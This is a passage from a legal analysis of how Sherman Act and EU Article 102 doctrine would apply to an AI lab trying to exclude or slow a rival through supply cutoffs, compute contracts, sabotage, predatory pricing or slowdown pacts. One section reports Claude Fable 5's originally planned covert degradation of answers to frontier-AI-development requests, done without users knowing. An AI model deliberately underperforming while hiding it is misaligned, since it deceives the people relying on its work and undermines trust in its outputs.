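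Danger might also excuse conduct that is plainly illegal. Amodei's proposal does not rely on this, and he would have little need for a waiver if it were true. Advocates of a pivotal act have to argue that danger is an excuse, probably through the necessity defence, or accept that A's executives may go to prison. In court, A would have to show how it knew that B's system was about to cause a disaster. Il Foglio complains that Amodei never explains how he arrived at six to twelve months, and B's lawyers would press A to explain how it reached its own prediction.

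People also disagree about whether the government can lend a company its authority, and whether it should. Amodei thinks officials could make coordination lawful by mediating it or waiving the rules. Ferguson and Sacks regard that as a gift to the companies. The waiver Amodei describes would protect both companies while they talked, but it would give A no power over B. If B left the talks, A would need the government to give B an order or to authorize A to act on its behalf.

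Finally, lawful means may not be enough. Kanter and Khan rely on each company's own caution and on enforcement of existing law. Amodei thinks the public needs binding rules because a single company that ignores the standards could endanger everyone. He also says American companies should not slow down alone while Chinese labs are free to advance, so his plan depends on C as well as B. Even a promise from C would be hard to check because, as The New Indian Express notes, a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

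## When excluding rivals becomes illegal monopolization

If talks with B fail, A could try to cut B off from what it needs, such as chips, data centres or access to A's own models. The main legal limit on this is Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which bans monopolization.

### What B would have to prove

The Supreme Court defined monopolization in United States v. Grinnell (1966), a case about a company with 87 percent of the market for centrally monitored alarm systems. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant has monopoly power and that it gained or kept that power through improper conduct. The Court contrasted such conduct with growth from "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident."

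Monopoly power is the power to control prices or exclude competition. Plaintiffs can rarely prove it directly, so they usually define a market and show that the defendant has a dominant share that new companies could not quickly take away. A market consists of products that customers treat as reasonable substitutes. Economists often test a proposed market by asking whether a single company that sold everything in it could profitably raise prices by about 5 percent. If too many customers would switch to something else, the proposed market is too narrow.

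Defining the market can decide the case. Du Pont made almost 75 percent of the cellophane sold in the United States but less than 20 percent of all flexible wrapping. In 1956 the Supreme Court accepted the wider market, and du Pont won. A could make a similar argument. Suppose American customers spend another $50 billion a year on older and freely downloadable models, which A does not sell. If these belong in the market, A's share falls from 60 percent to 40 percent ($60 billion of $150 billion). B would argue for a narrower market. If customers spend $30 billion on frontier models for writing software and $24 billion of that goes to A, A's share is 80 percent. Berin, Suzor and Cerione add in *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* that courts have yet to decide whether models, chips and cloud services are separate markets or a single one.

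The best-known guide to market shares comes from the 1945 case against Alcoa, the aluminium producer. Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90 percent was enough for a monopoly, 60 or 64 percent was doubtful, and 33 percent was certainly too little. All three levels came from different ways of measuring Alcoa's own share. A's 60 percent is in the doubtful range, which appeals courts have disagreed about since. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has said that courts generally require 65 percent. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has said that a share between 50 and 70 percent can occasionally be enough, so B would have a reason to sue in New York.

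B could also claim attempted monopolization, which doesn't require A to have a monopoly yet. Under Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan (1993), a plaintiff must prove anticompetitive conduct, a specific intent to monopolize, and a dangerous probability of success. The Supreme Court required evidence about the market and the defendant's power in it to prove that probability, and held that a jury cannot infer it from unfair conduct alone. If A forced B out and B's customers moved to the remaining sellers in proportion to their present shares, A would gain $20 billion in sales and hold 80 percent of the market. A court would probably find that this shows a dangerous probability of monopoly, so at a 60 percent share this is the safer claim for B to bring.

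### Whether any AI company has monopoly power now

No frontier lab clearly has monopoly power over AI models. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models had fallen from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent, while Anthropic's had risen from 12 to 40 percent. The estimate leaves out consumers and is now a year old, but by its figures the market leader lost almost half its share in two years.

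The technical lead also moves between companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and performance report for its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models, gives Fable 5 a score of 80 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of real software engineering tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6 percent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.2 percent. OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 models less than three months later. A company can't easily overcharge customers who can switch to a better model every few months.

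Consumer chatbots are a stronger candidate, since ChatGPT has led that market from the start. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI alleged in a lawsuit that ChatGPT had at least 80 percent of the market. OpenAI could answer that Google, Meta and xAI itself offer chatbots to the enormous number of people who already use their other products.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta held that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search, where it handled about 90 percent of queries, by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had become better placed to compete with it than traditional search companies had been for decades. But he wrote that "Google cannot use the same anticompetitive playbook for its GenAI products", as Berin and colleagues report, and he barred exclusive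 distribution contracts for its Gemini app. Google therefore faces limits on how it distributes an AI product without any finding that it has a monopoly in AI. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department appealed the next month.

In November 2025, Meta defeated the FTC's claim that it had monopolized personal social networking by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg found that TikTok and YouTube now compete with Meta, and he required the FTC to prove that Meta currently has monopoly power, regardless of any it had earlier. The FTC appealed in January 2026. If Boasberg's reasoning stands, A could defeat an FTC request for an injunction by losing its lead before trial. But the ruling depends on the wording of the FTC's own statute, so B could still seek damages for harm it suffered while A was dominant.

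Ajeya Cotra expects AI to speed up AI research and turn a short lead into a long one. If that happens, past turnover would be a poor guide, and a company could gain monopoly power faster than a court could hear a case about it.

### How courts judge the conduct

Most courts now follow the method that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. used in United States v. Microsoft (2001). Microsoft had more than 95 percent of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible personal computers, and the government accused it of crushing Netscape's web browser and the Java programming technology. The method has four steps:

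1. The plaintiff shows that the conduct harmed competition, and through it consumers. Harm to one competitor is not enough.
2. The defendant may offer a justification, such as a better product or lower costs.
3. The plaintiff may show that this justification is a pretext.
4. If the justification survives, the plaintiff must show that the harm to competition outweighs the benefit.

Neither Netscape nor Java could replace Windows at the time, though together they might have made it easier for other operating systems to compete. The court found it enough that excluding young competitors could reasonably contribute a great deal to keeping Microsoft's monopoly, and it did not require proof that Netscape and Java would have succeeded. This standard would help B, because A's whole purpose is to stop a system that B has not finished, and nobody could prove how well that system would have sold.

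### Refusing to supply a rival

A's mildest option is to stop selling its own models to B, which American law gives it wide freedom to do. In Verizon v. Trinko (2004), customers of a rival telephone company complained that Verizon had given the rival poor access to its network. The Supreme Court rejected the antitrust claim, reasoning that forced sharing can weaken the incentive to build anything worth sharing, and that judges are badly suited to setting the terms on which competitors deal with each other.

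The main exception is Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth for years. It ended the arrangement and refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at the full retail price. The rival's market share fell from about 20 percent to 11 percent over four seasons, and the jury's award was $7.5 million after trebling. In Trinko, the Court placed this decision at or near the outer limit of liability. It stressed that the ski company had given up a profitable arrangement, which suggested it was accepting a loss to hurt its rival.

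A would therefore be fairly safe if it had never supplied B. If B were a long-standing customer willing to pay the list price, the case would look more like Aspen. A's safety motive could make A's position worse, since A would be giving up revenue expressly to stop a competitor.

A 2026 decision by OpenAI came close to these facts. SpaceX, which already owned xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the company behind Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. It also says that Musk's companies had broken contracts before and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. Engadget's *OpenAI will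 pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that he had acknowledged that xAI trained its models on OpenAI's output.

OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years, just as the ski company had sold joint tickets for years, but the cases are otherwise different. Cursor's chief executive said that OpenAI's models served about 5 percent of its user traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, and developers could still have reached those models with their own accounts or through cloud services. Anthropic promised Cursor more computing capacity for Claude the same day. Cursor would have had great difficulty proving harm to competition.

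The cutoff benefited OpenAI commercially, since it sells its own coding tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes the withdrawal as turning access to models into a competitive instrument. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), which uses Cursor's new name, reports that OpenAI reversed its decision on 2 December after SpaceX accepted stronger protections on how it could use the models and their output. In a lawsuit, OpenAI could have argued that the reversal proved its worry about misuse was genuine, and Cursor could have argued that OpenAI should have asked for better terms before threatening to withdraw.

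Such refusals are becoming common. AI Central's *Access Revoked* describes how Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Two months later, Anthropic cut off OpenAI after discovering that OpenAI's employees had used Claude for internal tests.

A takes a larger risk if it restricts its customers' dealings with other companies. In Lorain Journal v. United States (1951), an Ohio newspaper with little local competition refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a new radio station. The Supreme Court held that this was attempted monopolization. A may decline to sell to B, but if it has a dominant share, it should not threaten to cut off access to its models for hospitals and banks that buy from B.

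### Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard against requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing specialized chips. This is the closest a lab has come so far to using its own product to slow its rivals. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the original wording, under which Fable 5 would still answer these requests but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without the user knowing. It would do this by altering the model's instructions, its internal activity while it ran, or some of its weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

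Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the covert limits "secret sabotage" and said they strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried the same. Both criticisms appear in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Anthropic apologized within about a day. It explained that a hidden safeguard was quicker to launch because people can probe a visible one for weaknesses, and admitted that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted by Willison).

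Anthropic kept the restriction. According to the system card as revised on 11 June, requests for help with frontier AI development go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Claude receive a refusal with a reason. Anthropic justifies the restriction on the grounds that it already forbids customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and that it worries about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. It had published the second concern in a risk report that February.

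Even the original policy would probably not violate Section 2. Anthropic did not clearly have monopoly power, and a seller with no duty to supply a rival may usually give it a weaker product. The secrecy is harder to defend. In the Microsoft case, the court condemned the company for misleading Java developers into believing its tools produced programs for any operating system, when the programs ran properly only on Windows. An AI researcher who relies on deliberately poor answers could similarly lose weeks on a bad design, which an open refusal would have prevented. A hidden downgrade might also be a deceptive practice under the FTC Act, whatever the company's market share.

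In a lawsuit over such a policy, the company's documents would contain evidence for both sides. Publishing the safety concern four months before launch would help Anthropic show that it was not a pretext. But the same system card also uses the phrase "competitive use safeguards", which a rival's lawyer would want to quote to a jury. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* finds that the best defence for withholding the help is that the ban on building competing models is otherwise hard to enforce. That is a sound commercial reason, but it has at least as much to do with protecting Anthropic's business as with public safety.

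### Exclusive contracts and buying up compute

A could also try to deny B computing power by signing exclusive contracts with the companies that supply it. Courts accept many exclusive contracts, because a supplier may need a guaranteed customer before it builds a data centre. Their legality depends largely on how much of the market they close to rivals, and for how long. Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, courts usually look for contracts that close off roughly 40 or 50 percent of the market. In the Microsoft case, the court said that a monopolist's contracts can violate Section 2 even below that level.

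Suppose data-centre operators have 10 gigawatts of suitable capacity to rent. If A reserves 2 gigawatts because it needs them, B can look elsewhere. If A's contracts forbid the owners of 7 gigawatts from serving B, B can compete for only the other 3. A could not defend itself by pointing out that B might build its own data centres. Dentsply, which had at least 75 percent of American sales of artificial teeth, barred its dealers from adding rival brands and argued that rivals could sell directly to dental laboratories. An appeals court rejected this defence in 2005 because direct sales were not a practical substitute for the dealers.

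The ChatGPT users whose antitrust claim against Microsoft was dismissed had made a related complaint. They alleged that Microsoft's exclusive deal to supply OpenAI's cloud computing had limited the capacity available to run ChatGPT, raising subscription prices and lowering quality.

A company can also exclude rivals by cutting them off from customers. X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas in August 2025, claiming that Apple had shut out xAI's Grok chatbot by building ChatGPT into its devices. Apple replied that the deal was not exclusive (Asianet Newsable, *Elon Musk Drops Apple From AI Antitrust Suit, Keeps Aiming At OpenAI*, 2026). On 14 September 2026, X and xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI, dropped their claims against Apple but kept those against OpenAI (Katz, *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*, 2026). The judge later refused to let OpenAI see the settlement, finding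 it irrelevant to the remaining case (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*). To win, SpaceXAI will have to define a chatbot market and show that preinstalling one competitor on Apple devices keeps rivals out of it, even though people can download other apps.

Instead of relying on contracts, A could outbid B for compute. The leading case is Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons (2007). Ross-Simmons, a sawmill company in Washington State, claimed that the much larger Weyerhaeuser had overpaid for alder logs to drive it out of business. A jury awarded Ross-Simmons $26 million, or about $79 million after trebling. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the verdict, applying the same demanding test it uses for selling below cost. The plaintiff must show that the high bids caused the buyer to lose money on its finished products, and that the buyer had a dangerous probability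 of recovering those losses later.

So A could pay twice the going rate for compute, use it to run profitable models and leave B short, without breaking Section 2. A faces more legal risk if it rents the compute and leaves it idle. In American Tobacco v. United States (1946), the Supreme Court upheld the criminal convictions of the three largest cigarette companies. The evidence included their purchases of cheap tobacco that their discount competitors relied on and that they could not show they had any use for themselves. That case involved a conspiracy, and no court seems to have dealt with a company that bought up compute to keep it switched off. But if A left the machines idle, it would at least lose the usual defence that it was trying to produce more.

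### Sabotage as exclusion

Damaging B's property is already illegal under other laws, but it can also be monopolization. The leading case is Conwood v. United States Tobacco (2002), about the market for moist snuff. United States Tobacco, which had about three quarters of the market, destroyed Conwood's display racks and removed Conwood's products from shops. The Sixth Circuit rejected the company's argument that such wrongs could never violate the antitrust laws, holding that they could in "rare gross cases," according to The Sling's *Union-Busting as an Unfair Method of Competition*. The conduct had gone beyond isolated incidents and had no legitimate business reason.

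The jury awarded Conwood $350 million, which was trebled to $1.05 billion. Conwood's expert had compared its growth in states where it was already well established with its growth in other states, and attributed the shortfall to the misconduct. Critics objected that other factors could have slowed its growth. If A had corrupted one enormous training run, B would have less evidence, because it would have no second run for comparison and its experts would have to estimate the sales of a model that never existed.

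A might argue that a single attack, however bad, is an isolated incident. The attack on Conwood took place in thousands of shops over years, and courts have been reluctant to treat every wrongful act between competitors as an antitrust violation. But wrecking the only training run of a company with a quarter of the market could harm customers more than removing snuff racks from shops for years. A would also have no procompetitive justification at the second step of the Microsoft method, since destroying a competitor's work does not improve A's product.

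### Whether a safety motive counts

A's reason for acting could matter at the second step, but courts accept only certain kinds of justification. A can argue that withholding a dangerous capability from everyone makes its own product safer. Anthropic, for example, restricts Fable 5 on biology and cybersecurity for ordinary customers and competitors alike. A would find it much harder to justify eliminating B's product on the ground that B's product is dangerous.

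The Supreme Court rejected that argument in the 1978 engineers' case discussed at the Chamber of Commerce's panel. It said that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute", because almost any product can cause serious harm. It left protecting the public from such dangers to Congress. The case concerned an agreement among competitors under Section 1, but its reasoning applies at least as strongly to one company that decides for itself whether another is safe.

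David Lawrence's theory that preventing a catastrophe increases output might help A present its fear in terms the court accepts. A could argue that B's system would destroy both the market and its customers. A would have to prove this to a jury while B's scientists testified that the system was safe, and B would point out that A could have warned the government instead. No court has considered a danger on this scale, so A might find a sympathetic judge, but its lawyers would be unwise to promise one.

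A's good intentions would not help it much on intent either. To prove attempted monopolization, the plaintiff must show that the defendant meant to gain a monopoly or destroy competition. A meeting at which executives decided to force B out of frontier AI would be strong evidence of this, even if they were frightened and had no interest in higher prices. Courts use evidence of intent mainly to predict what the conduct was likely to do, and A's plan would have been to leave customers without B's models.

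### Article 102 of the EU treaty

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, but it applies at lower market shares than US law does. Since a 1991 judgment against the chemical company AKZO, the EU's courts have presumed that a company with 50 percent of a market is dominant unless the circumstances are exceptional. The European Commission considers dominance unlikely only below 40 percent. If A had the same 60 percent share in Europe as in the United States, it would have to prove that it was not dominant. A company that is not dominant is safer in Europe, however, because Article 102 does not prohibit attempts to become dominant.

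European courts also hold that dominant companies have a special responsibility not to distort competition. These companies have less freedom to refuse a customer than Trinko allows. Traditionally, the refused company had to show that the product was indispensable. In February 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto system for cars, the EU's Court of Justice dropped that requirement for platforms that a dominant company has built for others to use. A sells access to its models to thousands of outside developers, so B could argue that the new rule covers them. The EU can also regulate virtual assistants under its Digital Markets Act, but regulators had not named any company's assistant under the Act by September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*).

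Article 102 allows a dominant company to justify its conduct on objective grounds, and safety can be one of them. Hilti, a maker of nail guns, tried this defence after refusing to supply cartridges to people who might use them with other companies' nails, which it said were dangerous. An EU court ruled against Hilti in 1991, holding that it is not a dominant company's job to act on its own to eliminate products that "rightly or wrongly, it regards as dangerous." Britain, where the dispute arose, already had laws against dangerous products and officials to enforce them, and Hilti had never asked those officials to act.

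## Selling below cost to drive rivals out

A could also cut its own prices below cost until B ran out of money, without interfering with B's suppliers or customers. This is predatory pricing, in which a seller accepts losses now to raise prices after its rivals have gone. Courts are wary of such claims because ordinary competition looks the same at first, and customers benefit from low prices either way.

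### The two-part test

The American rules come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp*, decided in 1993. Liggett, a cigarette maker that later took the name Brooke Group, sold cheap generic cigarettes. Brown & Williamson responded with steep discounts to wholesalers, and Liggett accused it of selling at a loss to push up the price of generics. Under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, a plaintiff with a complaint of this kind must prove two things:

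- The defendant's price was below an appropriate measure of the defendant's own cost.
- There was a dangerous probability that the defendant would recoup its losses, which means earning them back later by charging more than a competitive price.

To show recoupment, the plaintiff must first persuade the court that the target would probably give in, considering how long the losses would last and which company could better afford them. The plaintiff must then show that prices would probably rise and stay high long enough to repay the losses, including the time value of the money. If new sellers can enter the market easily, a judge may dismiss the case before trial.

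A jury awarded Liggett $49.6 million, or nearly $149 million after trebling, but the trial judge set aside the verdict and ruled for Brown & Williamson, and the appeals court and the Supreme Court upheld his ruling. The Supreme Court accepted that a jury could find that Brown & Williamson had sold below cost for about 18 months and meant to hurt Liggett. But Brown & Williamson had only 11 or 12 percent of the cigarette market. For the company to recover each dollar it lost, the industry would have had to earn about $9 in extra profit, because competitors would have collected the other $8.

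The U.S. Supreme Court had already expressed doubts about predatory pricing in Matsushita v. Zenith (1986), in which American television makers accused Japanese manufacturers of conspiring for two decades to sell at artificially low prices. The Court observed that the American companies RCA and Zenith still had the largest market shares. It thought a conspiracy that had achieved so little in twenty years probably did not exist, and it cited a consensus among commentators that predatory pricing schemes are "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful."

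Lina Khan challenged this view in a 2017 article about Amazon, before she chaired the FTC. She argued that years of losses can be rational when investors reward growth over profit, and that a company can recover those losses in parts of its business where a court would not look. Her description fits frontier AI well because investors have also funded years of losses there, but the two-part test has not changed.

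### Which costs count

The Supreme Court has never decided which measure of cost is appropriate. The most influential proposal is from Areeda and Turner's *Predatory Pricing and Related Practices under Section 2 of the Sherman Act* (1975). They reasoned that a company should be free to sell at its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. Company accounts rarely show marginal cost, so they instead used average variable cost, which is the total of the costs that change with output, such as materials and electricity, divided by the number of units. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition and Monopoly* summarizes the proposal as a rule that courts should conclusively presume a monopolist's price lawful if it is at or above average variable cost and unlawful if it is below.

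The two scholars admitted that a price above variable cost but below total cost could ruin a rival that was just as efficient but had less money. They accepted this because a higher minimum price would also protect inefficient companies and make customers pay more. According to the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp, most federal appeals courts had adopted marginal or average variable cost as the minimum by the mid-2000s. The exception was the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama and used average total cost.

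For an AI company, the argument would mostly be about training costs. Running a finished model costs more with every question customers ask, but training it costs the same however many customers use it. Training therefore looks like a fixed cost, which Areeda and Turner left out of their test.

Their practical advice supports the opposite conclusion. To make the test easier for courts, they suggested treating costs that a company records as direct expenses as variable, and costs it records as investments as fixed. American accounting rules generally require companies to expense research and development immediately, so much of the cost of a training run would count as variable. They also wrote that more costs become variable over a longer period, and a lab that must replace its model every few months can hardly stop training and stay in business. A would reply that the accounting rule is only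 a shortcut for finding costs that vary with sales. A probably has the better argument, but B has enough support to make this a real dispute.

### What a price war would cost Company A

AI companies charge software developers by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Suppose A charges American customers $5 per million tokens and sells 12 quadrillion tokens a year, which gives it the $60 billion in the example. Running the model costs $2 per million tokens, or $24 billion a year. Training costs $30 billion a year whatever the volume, so A has $6 billion left.

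A now cuts its price to $3. Its customers use more, many of B's customers switch, and A sells 20 quadrillion tokens. The table compares this with a deeper cut to $1.50, assuming for simplicity that sales would be the same.

| One year of American sales | Price of $3 | Price of $1.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $60 billion | $30 billion |
| Cost of running the model | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Cost of training | $30 billion | $30 billion |
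| Result if only running costs count | $20 billion gain | $10 billion loss |
| Result if training counts too | $10 billion loss | $40 billion loss |

If A charges $3 per million tokens, the case depends on whether the court counts training as a cost. If it doesn't, A's cost is $2, so B can't show that the price is below cost and loses at the first step, however much harm it has suffered. If the court does count training, A's cost is $3.50 and B can go on to argue recoupment.

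Suppose B gives up after a year and A raises its price to $6, a dollar above the old competitive price. If A sells 12 quadrillion tokens a year again, it earns an extra $1 billion a month. Its $10 billion loss comes to about $11 billion with 10 percent interest, so A needs 11 months to earn it back. If A had charged $1.50 for that year, it would need about 44 months. B would therefore like the court to count training costs when it compares price with cost, but to ignore them when it adds up the losses A must recover.

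The $3 price would hurt B badly even though it might be legal. B sells American customers 5 quadrillion tokens a year at $5 per million. If its running costs are the same as A's, it has $15 billion a year left to spend on training. If it matches A's price and keeps all its customers, it has $5 billion. Its investors would have to supply the other $10 billion every year or accept a smaller training run. A wants the smaller training run, but B's investors might pay, especially if they thought A would soon tire of its own losses.

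### What AI companies charge now

Some labs have openly sold particular products at a loss. Sam Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month subscriptions because people used them more than the company expected. Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers in July 2025 after one customer on a $200 plan consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of model usage. These examples are limited evidence of below-cost pricing, since a flat subscription can lose money on its heaviest users and still cover the cost of running the model for subscribers as a whole.

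Whether the companies as a whole sell below cost depends again on how training costs are counted. OpenAI reportedly took in about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and spent about $6.7 billion on research and development. In Dario Amodei's illustration of how such losses arise, a company spends $100 million training a model that brings in $200 million the next year. In that second year the company also spends $1 billion training the successor, so its accounts show a loss of $800 million although the first model paid for itself. A court that compared each model's revenue with the cost of training it would find the business profitable, while a court that used annual accounts would find that it sold below cost.

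Prices have also fallen quickly for reasons unrelated to predation. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023. In July 2024 it charged 15 cents for GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that users preferred to GPT-4 in blind comparisons. Much of this 200-fold reduction in 16 months came from cheaper ways of running models. Areeda and Turner would compare a price with the variable cost that the seller reasonably expected to reach, so A might defend its $1.50 price by showing that it expected its running costs to fall below that level within months.

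The same article would allow newcomers and small companies, but not a monopolist, to run short promotions at prices below cost. No lab clearly has monopoly power over AI models yet, so today's discounts are hard to condemn. A is more exposed legally because it already has 60 percent of the market.

### Whether A could earn the money back

B would have the most trouble showing that A could keep its price at $6 for 11 months. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make this doubtful. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. When A raised its price, cloud companies could offer a slightly older open model for little more than the cost of running it. A could still charge extra for its newest model, but only as much as customers would pay for a three-month advantage.

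Driving B out would not necessarily remove its technology from the market. Areeda and Turner point out that a bankrupt company's durable assets may pass to someone else. A buyer might acquire B's chips and model weights and finish the system that A wanted to stop.

B could respond that a new frontier lab needs billions of dollars and a large supply of chips, and that investors who had just watched A ruin B might not want to finance one. Large customers may also find it expensive to move their software to another model. But past turnover among the leading companies supports A, because a company that can lose half its market share in two years cannot count on monopoly profits.

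This defence would be weaker the further A's larger plan had succeeded. If A also stopped the developers of open-weight models, it would remove the competitors that would keep its later prices down. B's lawyers could then present the price war and the campaign against open models as parts of one scheme, and recoupment would look far more likely.

### European law does not require recoupment

The leading European case is the 1991 AKZO judgment, which also set the presumption of dominance at a 50 percent market share. AKZO, a chemical company, competed with ECS, a small British firm that sold flour additives and had begun selling one of them, benzoyl peroxide, to plastics manufacturers, an important market for AKZO. At two meetings in late 1979, AKZO threatened to cut its flour additive prices, below its cost of production if necessary, unless ECS left the plastics business. A would be making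 a similar threat if it told B to stop training or face a price war.

The European Court of Justice treated prices below average variable cost as abusive when a dominant company uses them to eliminate a competitor, and prices between average variable cost and average total cost as abusive if they are part of a plan to do so. In 1981 the weaker grade of benzoyl peroxide cost AKZO about £298 a tonne in variable costs and £558 in total, and AKZO offered it to one large group of mills for about £518. An internal note showed that AKZO had set this group's prices well below what its competitor ECS was charging. AKZO also offered low prices to independent mills that bought from ECS while charging its own independent customers more than total cost. The Court took this as evidence of a strategy to damage ECS.

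AKZO argued successfully that its labour costs were fixed, because they had not risen and fallen with output. The Court said that no cost is fixed or variable by nature. By that reasoning training is a fixed cost, but this would not protect A as it might in America. A's price of $3 would lie between the two thresholds, where a price is illegal if it is part of a plan to eliminate B. The European Commission's 2009 enforcement guidance uses slightly different measures, according to a summary by METI, Japan's economy ministry. The upper measure is long-run average incremental cost, which covers the fixed costs of developing a particular product and so would normally include training. According to the same summary, prices above average total cost are lawful under a 2012 judgment, so A would be safe at $3.50 or more.

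Tetra Pak, a packaging company, argued that nobody had shown it could recover its losses on cartons sold below cost in Italy. In *Tetra Pak II* (1996), the Court of Justice refused to require that proof, holding that authorities must be able to penalize predatory pricing whenever it risks eliminating competitors. Some lawyers read this as limited to Tetra Pak's circumstances. In 2009 the Court ruled against France Télécom, whose internet subsidiary had planned to win a dominant share first and make profits later, and confirmed that a finding of abuse does not require proof that the company could recover its losses, according to CMS's *ECJ clarifies test for predatory pricing*.

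The economic consultancy Oxera criticizes this approach in *Establishing predation* (2018). It argues that predatory prices are an investment in a future monopoly, so if the seller could never charge a monopoly price later, the low price should count as competition, not predation. The European rule has the advantage that an authority can act before a competitor disappears, without having to predict prices several years ahead.

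### If A never intends to raise its prices

A might want B gone purely for safety and be willing never to recover its losses. This would help A under Brooke Group, in which the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that failed predation is generally good for consumers, who get lower prices and never pay for them later. The Court added that even "an act of pure malice" against a competitor does not, without more, violate the federal antitrust laws, so acting from a sincere fear of catastrophe should not by itself violate them either.

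A would still have to persuade the court that prices would stay down. Recoupment depends mainly on what the market would allow, and once B was gone, A might have 80 percent of sales and investors who wanted their money back. A promise from its current executives would carry little weight. Long contracts capping prices at $5 would be better evidence. A could afford them because $5 was the competitive price, and returning to that price would not recoup any of its losses.

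A wants customers to go without B's next model, a possible harm that the test barely measures. The model might cure diseases or write better software, or it might be as dangerous as A believes. B could argue that losing it hurts customers as much as a higher price would. But under Brooke Group, low prices count as a benefit unless higher ones are likely to follow, so B would have trouble fitting the loss into a pricing claim.

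EU law would probably treat A more harshly than US law. In AKZO, the Court of Justice reasoned that a dominant company has no interest in pricing below variable cost except to eliminate competitors and then raise prices. A wants only to eliminate its competitor, but since Tetra Pak II the plan to raise prices does not need proof. A's records of meetings about forcing B out for the sake of humanity would help it in an American court by showing that it never sought monopoly profits, but in the EU courts they would be evidence of a plan to eliminate a competitor.

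## Agreements among AI companies to slow down

A price war would cost A billions of dollars, and B might survive it. Offering B a deal in which both companies stop training more capable models would be cheaper. That deal falls under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, where A's market share matters much less than it does under Section 2. Even two companies with small shares can violate Section 1, depending on what they agree to.

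Section 1 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the ban to cover only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff therefore has to prove that an agreement existed and that it was unreasonable.

### What counts as an agreement

Companies can make an illegal agreement without signing anything. Courts look for "a conscious commitment to a common scheme", which they can infer from behaviour. In Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients. He asked them to stop supplying recent films to cinemas that charged less than 25 cents. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed the letter with each other, but they largely did what it asked. The Supreme Court held that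 this was enough to show an agreement, because each distributor knew that the plan depended on the others and took part.

Similar behaviour alone does not prove an agreement. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), customers complained that the regional telephone companies had stayed out of each other's territories. The Court ordered the case dismissed because each company could have had its own reasons for staying out. Plaintiffs therefore look for conduct that would make no sense for one company unless the others did the same. A long delay by A might qualify, since A would lose $20 billion in American sales if B carried on. A would answer that its fear of an accident was reason enough to delay, whatever B did.

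A also takes a risk by inviting B to slow down, even if B never answers. The FTC has treated unaccepted invitations to collude as unfair methods of competition. In 2006 it settled such a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts. Valassis's chief executive had used a call with stock analysts to tell the company's only real rival how their price war could end. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Felstead describes this as a market leader publicly offering to halt its most lucrative products if its competitors do the same. The FTC would have a weaker case than it had against Valassis, since Anthropic was taking part in a public debate about safety and did not mention prices. But Anthropic's conditional wording resembles an offer.

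### Why limits on output are usually illegal

Agreements to fix prices, divide customers or restrict output are normally illegal per se, so courts do not consider whether they had any benefits. Restricting output has much the same effect as fixing prices, because buyers who compete for fewer goods pay more. In NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), the Supreme Court said that courts condemn both because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high".

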